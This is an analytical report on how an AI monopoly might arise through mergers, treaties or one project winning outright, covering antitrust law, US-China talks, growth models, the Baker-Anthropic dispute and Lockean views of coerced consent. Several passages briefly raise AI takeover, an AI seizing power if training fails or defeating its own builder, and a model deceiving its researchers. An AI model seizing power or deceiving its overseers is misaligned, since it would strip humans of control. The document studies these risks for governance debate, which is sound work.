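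OpenAI kept the clause in its published charter after it reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. It is hard to say how much force the clause has now. The charter is a public pledge and not a contract, so no rival could enforce it, and OpenAI itself would judge whether a competitor was close enough to AGI and sufficiently concerned with safety. Anthropic and Google have each led the field at some point this autumn, and OpenAI has gone on competing with both, which suggests that it does not think either has met the conditions.

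Even if OpenAI kept the promise, the other companies would still be in the race. An AI monopoly would need all the leading companies to combine or stand aside, and American competition law makes that difficult. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Laboratories would probably argue that competition is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court held that competitors cannot justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

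Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, and the Defense Production Act already contains a limited one. The president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. A president who wanted the laboratories to cooperate on safety might well use this power. Using it to merge the whole frontier industry would stretch the law considerably, and competition authorities in Europe and elsewhere could still object.

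Shareholders are a smaller obstacle than they may seem. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. That gives them a defence if they decide to help a rival. Alphabet, which owns Google, is not a public benefit corporation, but courts usually leave ordinary business decisions to its directors too. Shareholders would normally have to approve an outright merger, though, and they would expect a good price.

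A voluntary merger therefore seems unlikely unless a government wants it. In that case, the companies would be agreeing to a merger that the government could also force on them, and the result would look much like the forced consolidation that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

### Agreements that create no monopoly

Several well-known proposals would also end the race by agreement, but without giving one body sole control of the most advanced AI. They are easy to confuse with MacAskill's because they use many of the same tools, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres.

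Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040. They also enter what the forecasters call mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could presumably destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed.

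Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal would work between countries that expect each other to cheat. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move the chips to licensed data centres that each side could audit. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training AI on the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek would go on training and selling models, up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together.

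Plan A and Intelsat for AGI differ over where safety comes from. MacAskill wants one developer so far ahead that it can wait without being overtaken. The AI Futures Project wants many developers who can see one another's work, so that nobody gains by rushing. Plan A avoids giving a single organisation the only superintelligence, but it depends on American and Chinese inspectors working in each other's data centres for years. It also concentrates some power, because two governments would set the limit for everyone, while other countries would be observers without a real vote. An AI monopoly combines the power to build with the power to stop others. Under Plan A, the two governments would have the power to stop others, but many companies could still build.

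Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop the race by halting the development of advanced AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since better methods could produce dangerous systems without larger runs.

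Some existing models already exceed the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the permitted amount of computing. People could keep using current AI, but the treaty would delay further progress, possibly for decades. The MIRI team admits that the treaty would forgo useful AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. They still prefer it to a joint project, because a joint project would go on to build superintelligence.

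Forethought has considered a much shorter halt. When AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would stop frontier development for one month and invite other nations to draft treaties. A month is very little time for that, and Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model he calls open global investment, in which private companies would develop AGI. People, companies and governments in many countries, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares in those companies and receive votes and profits. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that property law is older and sturdier than any institution governments might invent for AGI, and that the present situation is already fairly close to his model.

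Bostrom's plan creates no monopoly if several companies compete. He also describes a version with one company, which governments would favour over its competitors and allow to buy them up. That company could become an AI monopoly with the agreement of the shareholders who sold to it. Foreign governments with their own frontier projects might not have agreed to anything. Bostrom expects some rival states to keep their projects going, perhaps with a little less urgency if they owned part of the leading company.

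### Real agreements in December 2026

No public agreement pools the development of advanced AI, and the agreements that governments have reached or proposed are much more limited. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, promising to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The signatories include six of MacAskill's nine founders, so these countries already cooperate, but they are sharing the use of AI and not giving up the right to build it. China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, as Asia Times (2026) reported.

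On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a Manchester charter on AI. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists four parts: people must be able to intervene when a system departs from its goals, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to test models, and governments should encourage good uses and limit misuse. The charter is only a proposal and would not halt AI development or bring it under a single organisation.

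The talks between the United States and China matter most for an agreed monopoly, because a treaty without China could leave the main race running. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September. President Trump then played down the prospects for his summit with President Xi Jinping, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit still produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November.

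The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the dialogue as a way for the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Warnings and shared tests could make a later treaty easier to verify, but neither requires anyone to slow down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not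 act autonomously in major military operations. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

These guardrails are hard to assess. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Even with full compliance, the understanding would limit only one use of AI and leave both countries free to build the most powerful systems they could.

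In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent separates the agreement from the competition for AI supremacy and argues that American laboratories must keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. At the press conference where he mentioned guardrails, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Someone who believes that has little reason to share the prize, unless he also fears losing or thinks that winning would be dangerous.

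The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

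## The case for letting one first mover win outright

The United States and China have agreed on little more than a channel for warnings, so an AI monopoly may be more likely to come from one project winning than from several joining together. Some people think this would also be better, as long as the right side won. They assume that a lead in AI can become control over everyone else's AI, and that a winner without partners would be free to be careful.

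### How a lead could become a conquest

Forethought points out that whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it obeys. This first step comes before the project has any unusual power. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including when the written rules are unclear or someone wants to change them. If the training works, the board controls the AI and any later systems it helps build. If the training fails, the AI might take power itself, in which case no human would have won.

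The project then sets its AI to work on improving AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), draws on research by Eth and Davidson, who estimate that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months. They think that automating the research could cut this to one or two months. Suppose two projects start level, but only one automates its research, so its software efficiency doubles every two months while its rival's still doubles every six. After a year its software would be 64 times as efficient as at the start and its rival's four times, so it would get 16 times as much out of the same chips. This assumes that nothing leaks and that progress doesn't get harder, which is optimistic. In his own calculations, Sytsma assumes that only a quarter of the extra speed becomes a lasting gap between the two sides,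 because rivals learn and imitate.

By this point the project might have a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It could then disarm its rivals, outgrow them or outmanoeuvre them. To disarm a nuclear power, it would have to prevent retaliation as well as win the battle.

An AI monopoly requires much less than world domination. The leading project only has to stop others from building the most advanced AI, and reliably sabotaging their training runs might be enough. Forethought adds that the project could choose to give its power back, for example by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

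Forethought says the outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can get without outside help. Anthropic, for example, rents 220,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the newsletter *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*. SpaceX also owns xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and could take back the chips if Anthropic began to pull away from everyone else.

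Speed matters because rivals who see the danger can combine against the leader. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a LessWrong post, uses "escape velocity" to mean gaining self-sustaining power faster than the threatened parties can notice, coordinate and respond. It cites Napoleon's France as a power that moved faster than its enemies could coordinate, then slowed down and lost to a coalition. By this reasoning, a ten-year transition to superintelligence would be much less likely to produce a single winner than one that took two or three years.

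### Why a company is the least likely winner

Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government to get this far, mainly because the company's own government is stronger and can seize it. That view gained some support in June, when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), which showed that Anthropic could not decide for itself which countries used its product, let alone rule them.

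One reason for doubt is the LessWrong post's claim that Anthropic has held its own in disputes with the American government because its technology is so hard to replace. In the comments, the poster adds that the leading company has great bargaining power when it is well ahead of the next one. If Anthropic and OpenAI stayed about level, he would expect parts of the US government to win, together with a few key groups of developers. Three companies have held or shared first place this autumn, so a government could still turn to another supplier if one refused to cooperate. It would lose that option if one company got far ahead.

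A company that won would also have a problem with whom its AI obeys. If the AI obeyed the chief executive, the result would probably be a dictatorship. If it obeyed the company's normal governance, Forethought worries that the chief executive could outwit, make a deal with or ignore the board. Even if that didn't happen, the largest shareholders would control something close to a world government. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the company's votes through a special class of stock, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion piece from November. A separate trust can appoint and remove board members. Neither the founders nor the trustees took their roles to govern anyone outside the company.

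A government project would have no stronger authority at home to stop it. Only other countries could stop it, by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply until they received the model's weights.

### Winning by growth

Sytsma describes a decisive economic advantage, a way of winning that needs no weapons and might not need an intelligence explosion. A country or bloc has this advantage when its early lead reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower can no longer close it by changing its policies. Sytsma distinguishes this capacity to dominate from an intention to do so.

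His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how good each bloc's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how widely each bloc has put AI to work in its economy.
- **Hardware:** how much computing equipment each bloc has to run it on.

The gaps can reinforce one another. Better AI is easier to deploy, and wide deployment produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. But followers also copy technology, markets fill up and rivals build their own data centres, all of which close the gaps. Whether the gaps grow or shrink depends on which forces are stronger.

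When hardware is plentiful, Sytsma has a simple test for whether a lead compounds. Let β be how strongly deployment improves the technology, and ρ how strongly better technology widens deployment. Let λx and λz be the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps change when left alone, with negative numbers meaning that they shrink. Even if both gaps would shrink by themselves, the lead compounds when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. In one of his illustrations, each gap shrinks at about 20% a year on its own, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Their product, 0.81, is greater than 0.04, so the lead grows. In another, each gap shrinks at about 25% a year on its own, and β and ρ are 0.05 and 0.1. Their product, 0.005, is less than 0.0625, so the lead fades.

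A hardware shortage slows the leader down, but it can also protect the leader's position. If income pays for chips and chips produce more income, the richer bloc can keep buying the scarce chips that the poorer one lacks. In an extreme example from Sytsma, the leader has 100 times the follower's income and spends a tenth of it on hardware. The follower would need ten years of its entire income to match one year of that spending.

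Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, each following two blocs for 20 years. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years, and investment responded to success either quickly or slowly. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs tended back towards parity. The length of the head start had almost no effect on how often this happened, but it did affect how often the leader became 100 times richer than the follower, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster every year for two decades.

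| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma chose the ranges himself, and he says there is no past evidence for several of the most important parameters, including β and ρ. He let λx range from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive value means that a better AI speeds up its own improvement, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed something like an intelligence explosion from the start.

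Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 assumed that AI improves itself (a positive λx). About 78% of the runs that assumed self-improvement reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. When the leader pulled ahead but fell short of a 100-fold gap, it was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. So growth alone could produce a dominant bloc, but in this model it rarely does so within 20 years unless AI also accelerates its own progress.

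The model assumes that AGI can do all human work, that people can deploy it reliably, and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. Even a 100-fold lead in income would not by itself create an AI monopoly, because the poorer bloc could still train smaller models. The leader would also have to take steps such as buying up the chip supply or threatening anyone who sold to its rival. It would be well placed to do so, and might not need to use military force.

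### The argument for a single winner

The best argument for this route starts from the weaknesses of a treaty. The members of MacAskill's project would have to vote before deploying a model and negotiate again once they had built AGI. A lone first mover would have one chain of command. If its researchers found that a model was deceiving them, the person in charge could stop the training run immediately, without asking eight other governments.

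A single winner would also have no partner who might cheat. Members of a joint project could take what they learned and continue in secret, and each would worry that the others were doing so. Letting one first mover win would avoid years of negotiation while AI kept improving. This is a serious advantage if MacAskill is right that governments may only become willing to sign an agreement when little time is left.

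The leader could use its lead to work on safety. A project two years ahead could pause for 18 months to test its systems and still be in front, which a project in a close race could not do. This is why many people who worry about AI would like somebody careful to be well ahead.

This last point is the most attractive part of the case, but the leader needs the same lead both to work on safety and to win. Its rivals catch up during every month it spends on safety, so a project that paused long enough to be careful might no longer be far enough ahead to win. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States is six months ahead of the nearest Chinese company, which would leave very little time for safety work.

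The leader could disable its rivals first and then take as long as it liked to work on safety. But to disable them it would probably need an AI powerful enough to defeat other governments, and it would have to trust that AI before doing the slow safety work that the victory was meant to make possible. The plan works if an AI can be strong enough to stop rivals and still be easy to control, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

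A treaty names its members in advance, but someone who supports a race has to accept whoever comes first. In practice, people argue only that their own country or company should win, and that case looks quite different to everyone else.

### From a decisive lead to rules for the frontier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). If that is true, he thought, the United States and its allies must not come second.

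Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar view that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off giving up the competition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The entente combines the two routes to an AI monopoly, because its members would join freely but its adversaries would accept terms from a stronger power, as Hobbes's defeated people do.

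By 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on limiting the leaders, including his own company. In August he wrote on X that AI tends to concentrate power because of scaling laws rather than regulation. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data, so the best models tend to belong to whoever can afford the most. He said Anthropic favoured rules that slow down the very best models but don't restrict companies that are catching up. Such rules would make it harder for one American company to get far ahead of the others.

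Amodei still wants a lead over China. In July, he called for tighter controls on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that reach authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Together, his positions would preserve that lead while narrowing the gaps between companies.

Anthropic also still argues that safety depends on being in front. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin attributes to the company the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The NDTV piece says the company justifies its rapid work on self-improving AI as necessary to get ahead of the "least cautious actors". Every company in the race could make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all acted on it, none would slow down.

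A government might want to lead in AI so that nobody can threaten it, so that it can bargain from strength, or so that it has time for safety work. None of these goals requires it to stop others from building advanced AI forever. If a rival were about to catch up, a government that wanted only a lead would speed up or make a deal, while one that wanted an AI monopoly would stop the rival.

Chip controls fall between the two, since they hold a rival back but don't disable it. Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" describes a lead so large that the other side would have to trust the leader's good intentions. If an American project could dominate China, Beijing would have trouble telling whether it intended to.

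### The Baker–Anthropic exchange

In August 2026 a public argument broke out over whether Anthropic expects to outlast every other private company. Gavin Baker, an investor who runs Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him about a remark by Amodei. According to Kahn's report of Baker's account, Amodei had said that Anthropic could one day be the last private company left anywhere. Baker described a future in which only Anthropic and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. David Sacks, a host of the podcast and President Trump's former AI adviser, called the idea hubristic.

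Anthropic denied it. Sholto Douglas, who works on the company's AI, called the claim "completely false" on 14 August, and its communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Douglas pointed to an essay Amodei had published in January and said that Anthropic worried most about the concentration of economic power, according to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*. Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public statements.

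Amodei replied the next day that Baker had offered a false choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that good institutions can spread power too, as courts do when they protect people who would fare badly under mob justice. Kahn reports that Amodei also distinguished the claim that AI concentrates economic power from the claim that only one or a few companies will exist. Sacks noticed that Amodei had not directly denied making the remark. He summed up the dispute by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

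The exchange gives little reason to think Amodei said it. Baker was repeating what others had told him, two Anthropic employees flatly denied it, and Baker accepted the correction. Amodei didn't repeat the denial himself, but that is weak evidence that he said it, since his company had already issued one.

The LessWrong post gives reasons someone at Anthropic might believe the prediction. If AI can replace most workers, a small company can no longer beat a large one by being cleverer or quicker, because the large one can run as many clever, quick agents as it can pay for. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, and the post suggests that the company expects such growth to continue. One commenter adds that copies of the same AI may cooperate better than AIs from different companies, which would help the largest company grow without the usual inefficiency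 of large organisations.

These are reasons to expect a few very large companies, and perhaps one. But revenue is different from a lead in capability, and Anthropic's fast growth has not stopped OpenAI and Google from building models about as good. Douglas and Amodei make a stronger point about open models, which is that if anyone can download a model but only a few companies can afford to run it on a large scale, those companies still hold most of the power. Sacks's preference for distributing AI does not answer that, because publishing a model's weights does not distribute the chips needed to run it.

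### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the race advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is a terrible idea.

Their first reason is the risk of war. If China knows an American project could soon overcome its nuclear deterrent, it has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions: the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself. Advocates of racing can't rely on the first, because they assume governments are well informed. A project that needs enormous data centres would be hard to keep secret. And if the rival has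 a good chance of winning, racing is no longer a safe strategy for the United States.

Their second reason is loss of control. An AI that could defeat a superpower could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such fast growth would also make the AI hardest to control. This directly challenges the idea of using a lead to work on safety, because the kind of progress that produces a large lead would leave the least time for that work.

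Their third reason is that whoever controlled such an AI would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, so if a country raced to protect its democracy, winning the race might end that democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that nobody raced, and races only because it expects the other to. Two governments in a trust dilemma can escape it if each can check what the other is doing.

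This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, but it doesn't defeat the whole case for a first mover. As Katzke and Futerman say, it doesn't apply to the general technological lead that most American politicians favoured in 2024. It is also weaker against a slow victory by growth, because a rival would have no single moment when it clearly had to act or lose, and Sytsma's results suggest that a follower doesn't always catch up when progress is gradual. But extreme gaps were rare in his simulations without self-improving AI, so Katzke and Futerman's assumption that rivals can keep pace with gradual progress is still reasonable in most cases.

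Their solution has a more serious gap. They thought governments could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. In late 2026 the companies closest to the frontier sell their best models to ordinary businesses, and Forethought is unsure whether anyone can separate the ability to automate AI research from other abilities. If governments can't check each other, the trust dilemma remains, and each may still decide to race. Katzke and Futerman have shown that racing is dangerous, but a government that expects the other side to race anyway will want to know whether losing would be worse.

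### Barak's objection to any monopoly

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, writes in *All Watched Over* (2026) that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," including companies, governments and the AI itself. He says the essay represents only his own views. In his view, even a kind and wise AI that looked after everybody would be a dictator, and a model's good character cannot replace democratic decisions.

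Barak agrees that scaling laws push towards larger and more expensive systems, and he worries that concentrated power could be the default. But he says these laws do not determine who owns the systems or what they may do, and that people and legislators can still choose to give up some efficiency or safety for freedom. He compares AI to the communist spies of the McCarthy period and the terrorists that the US National Security Agency was watching when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Some of those threats were real, but Barak thinks they did not justify the loss of liberty. He also doubts that a monopoly would be temporary, since revolutions that promise freedom often end in authoritarian rule.

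That last point weakens the hope that a first mover would win, make the world safe and then hand its power back. Forethought says the leader could choose to do that, but Barak gives a reason to expect that it wouldn't. His objection also applies to MacAskill's project, but less strongly, because that project would at least begin with several governments able to block one another.

Barak's comparisons are less convincing about the size of the danger. A spy or a terrorist could do terrible harm, but neither could end human control over the future, which many supporters of an AI monopoly fear. Someone who thinks that risk is high could agree with Barak about McCarthy and still want one careful project in charge. He says that society should be empirical about the risks, which is sensible when people can learn from mistakes but less helpful when a mistake can't be corrected.

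Barak also says little about what a democracy should do if a rival government is trying to win outright. He explains why several competing developers would be better than one, but an advocate of a decisive American lead could agree and reply that China may not leave that option open. If a reader expects a single winner regardless, Barak's essay gives them no way to choose between the possible winners.

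## Whether consent under threat counts, and whose consent is needed

One way to choose between possible winners is to ask whether any of them would have a right to its power. Hobbes thought a conqueror gained that right when the defeated people promised to obey, even if they promised out of fear. A generation later, John Locke thought such a promise was not binding. If Locke is right, a monopoly formed by agreement could have a claim to obedience that one won by conquest lacks. But its members must have been free to refuse, and that can be doubtful when a treaty is between very unequal powers.

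### Locke's answer to Hobbes

In chapter 16 of his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke imagines that a robber breaks into his house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him seal deeds giving away his estate. The robber gains no title this way, and Locke thinks an unjust conqueror gains none either. Wearing a crown or leading an army only makes the offence worse. Because a conquered people, unlike the robber's victim, has no court to go to, Locke thinks it may fight back, and its children may fight after it, until they recover a government that the majority accepts.

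Hobbes held that a promise to a captor is binding where there is no government, because no law there forbids the bargain. Locke replied that the law of nature applies even there. That law obliges people to keep their promises, but extorting a promise violates it, so it cannot also oblige the victim to perform. Forced promises, he wrote, "bind not at all". If someone takes my horse by force, he must give it back, and I may take it back if he won't. Locke treated a promise the same way. He added that it makes no difference that the victim gave the promise himself, just as handing my purse to a thief doesn't make it his.

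Locke can therefore accept Hobbes's point that a frightened man still chooses. They disagree instead about whether people can wrong one another before they have a government. Hobbes thought everyone in that condition has a right to everything, so a threat wrongs nobody. Locke thought people already have a right to their lives and goods, and that governments are in the same position towards one another as people without a government. Anyone who believes that one country can wrong another, even when no court can stop it, is closer to Locke.

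Locke's rule covers only force used without right, so he treats a conqueror with a just cause separately. Such a conqueror gains absolute power over the lives of those who took part in the war against him. Citizens who did not support the war owe him nothing, because they never gave their government the power to do wrong, and the fighters' children are free. He may take reparations, but Locke estimates that a war seldom destroys more than a year or two of a country's produce, which is worth far less than the country itself.

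Suppose a government attacked an AI project's data centres and the project responded by disabling that government's AI. Locke would let the project collect damages, but it is hard to derive from that a right to stop the country's engineers, and their children, from ever training a frontier model again. The project could argue that a ban is part of defending itself, and Locke does not discuss disarmament in this chapter. However, self-defence would justify a ban only while the danger lasted.

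A project that only got ahead of its rivals is a harder case. Locke objects to force, and to fraud later backed by force, and building a better model involves neither. The rivals might become so dependent on the leader that they would sign almost anything, even though nobody had threatened them. Their complaint would begin when the leader stopped them from building their own models. It would have to do so at some point, because a leader that lets others catch up does not have an AI monopoly.

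### Treaties signed under threat

Before the First World War, international lawyers took a view closer to Hobbes's and generally accepted a treaty as valid even if a victor had imposed it. That changed after governments renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Treaty of 1928 and banned the threat or use of force in the Charter of the United Nations. Under Article 52 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles.

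Coercion has heavier consequences under the convention than most other defects. It voids the whole treaty, and the parties cannot keep selected clauses. A government that signed because of a mistake, a fraud or a bribe loses its right to object if it later accepts the treaty, in words or by conduct. That rule does not cover coercion, so a government that gave in to a threat of force can still object after years of compliance. The convention, like Locke, treats aggressors differently, since they may have to accept obligations that follow from lawful action against them under the Charter.

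Article 52 does not cover economic pressure. The delegates condemned pressure, "whether military, political, or economic", to make a state conclude a treaty, but they did so in a separate declaration attached to the conference's final act (United Nations, 1969) rather than in the convention. A treaty obtained by threatening a trade embargo is therefore still valid under Article 52. Governments later recalled a duty to refrain from economic coercion in the preamble to the *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (United Nations, 1970), but this did not change the rule on treaties.

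Newly independent countries had good reason to want strong rules against coercion. In comments reproduced by AALCO, an Asian and African legal organisation, Sierra Leone pointed to former colonies that had long lived under one-sided "gin-bottle" agreements. But governments routinely use trade as a bargaining tool, and a rule that voided every treaty signed under economic pressure might void a great many. At the International Law Commission (1966), the UN body that drafted the convention, one speaker warned that treaties would become unstable if no impartial body decided what counted as coercion.

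The convention does little to address that worry. A government that claims coercion can start a conciliation procedure through the UN secretary-general. The International Court of Justice has a role only in disputes about treaties that conflict with the most basic norms of international law. A country that an AI project had threatened with attack might therefore have an excellent legal argument but no court able to rule on it.

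### Five cases, from free to forced

Agreements vary in how free they are, and a legal test based on the use of force misses much of that variation. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give the example of a weak democracy that joins the World Trade Organization. Nobody forces it to sign, but staying out would harm it so much that they call its participation "hardly voluntary". An AI monopoly could put much stronger countries in the same position.

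Whether a case is closer to agreement or conquest depends partly on what the weaker side would have lost by refusing, whether it could have won better terms, and whether it can leave.

| Case | Cost of refusing | Chance of better terms | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal partners** merge their projects | The race goes on, with risks for everyone | Good, because each needs the others | Open, as long as members keep the means to start again |
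| **A club led by the strongest**, where the others have some vetoes | The leader goes ahead without them | Fair, especially if the others bargain together | Depends on the treaty, and gets harder as members' own skills fade |
| **Join or be shut out of trade** | Loss of chips, AI services and markets | Poor, because the members have already settled the terms | Open in law, at the price of the same losses |
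| **Terms dictated after victory** | Renewed attack | Whatever the victor chooses to concede | Closed by the victor |
| **Takeover with no terms** | There is no offer to refuse | None | None |

The writers and lawyers disagree about where on this scale consent stops counting. Hobbes would find consent in every row except the last, since even a beaten enemy consents if he promises to obey. Under Article 52, consent stops counting when the terms follow an unlawful threat of force. Buchanan and Keohane would doubt consent even in the middle row, at least for weak countries. A supporter who calls an AI monopoly agreed therefore has to say which standard it meets.

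The cost of refusing can mislead because it does not show who is to blame for that cost. Equal partners might merge because they were all terrified of the race between them, though none had wronged the others. Japan would be under heavy pressure if it joined a project because the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, but the United States would only be saying that it would continue its own work. The case is different if the stronger side creates the danger in order to offer protection from it, or threatens to do something it has no right to do. This is Locke's question again, and it can't be answered from the table.

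A treaty can also become less voluntary while governments negotiate it. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume accepts that the first governments must have rested on consent, because people are nearly equal in bodily strength and no one man could have subdued a multitude. The fleets and armies that could do so came only after governments existed. The leading AI developers are close enough today that none could dictate terms to the rest. If one government's project pulled far ahead, a treaty that looked like a partnership when diplomats drafted it could be an ultimatum by the time anyone signed it.

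### Where Intelsat for AGI falls

MacAskill offers different countries different deals, so his project would sit at several points on this scale at once.

The United States would be the strongest member, yet he lists a series of threats that others could use to make it join:

- The chip-supplying countries could refuse to sell it processors or the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chipmaking requires, or could supply China instead.
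- Governments could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI products.
- Other democracies could build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI", and threaten to cut corners on safety or sell its weights to China. They could also buy as many chips as possible and offer them only to an international project.
- Some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States went ahead alone.

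MacAskill admits that much of this looks unlikely now, but he expects that to change if governments come to believe that AGI is near. He also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little by agreeing.

Most of these threats are economic, so they would not make the treaty void. But if the United States signed because of a threat of strikes or war, the treaty would be void under Article 52 of the Vienna convention, and American lawyers could say so years later, after the project had built AGI. (The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.) Governments that want a lasting agreement would do well to avoid military threats, which would give the strongest member a legal excuse to leave.

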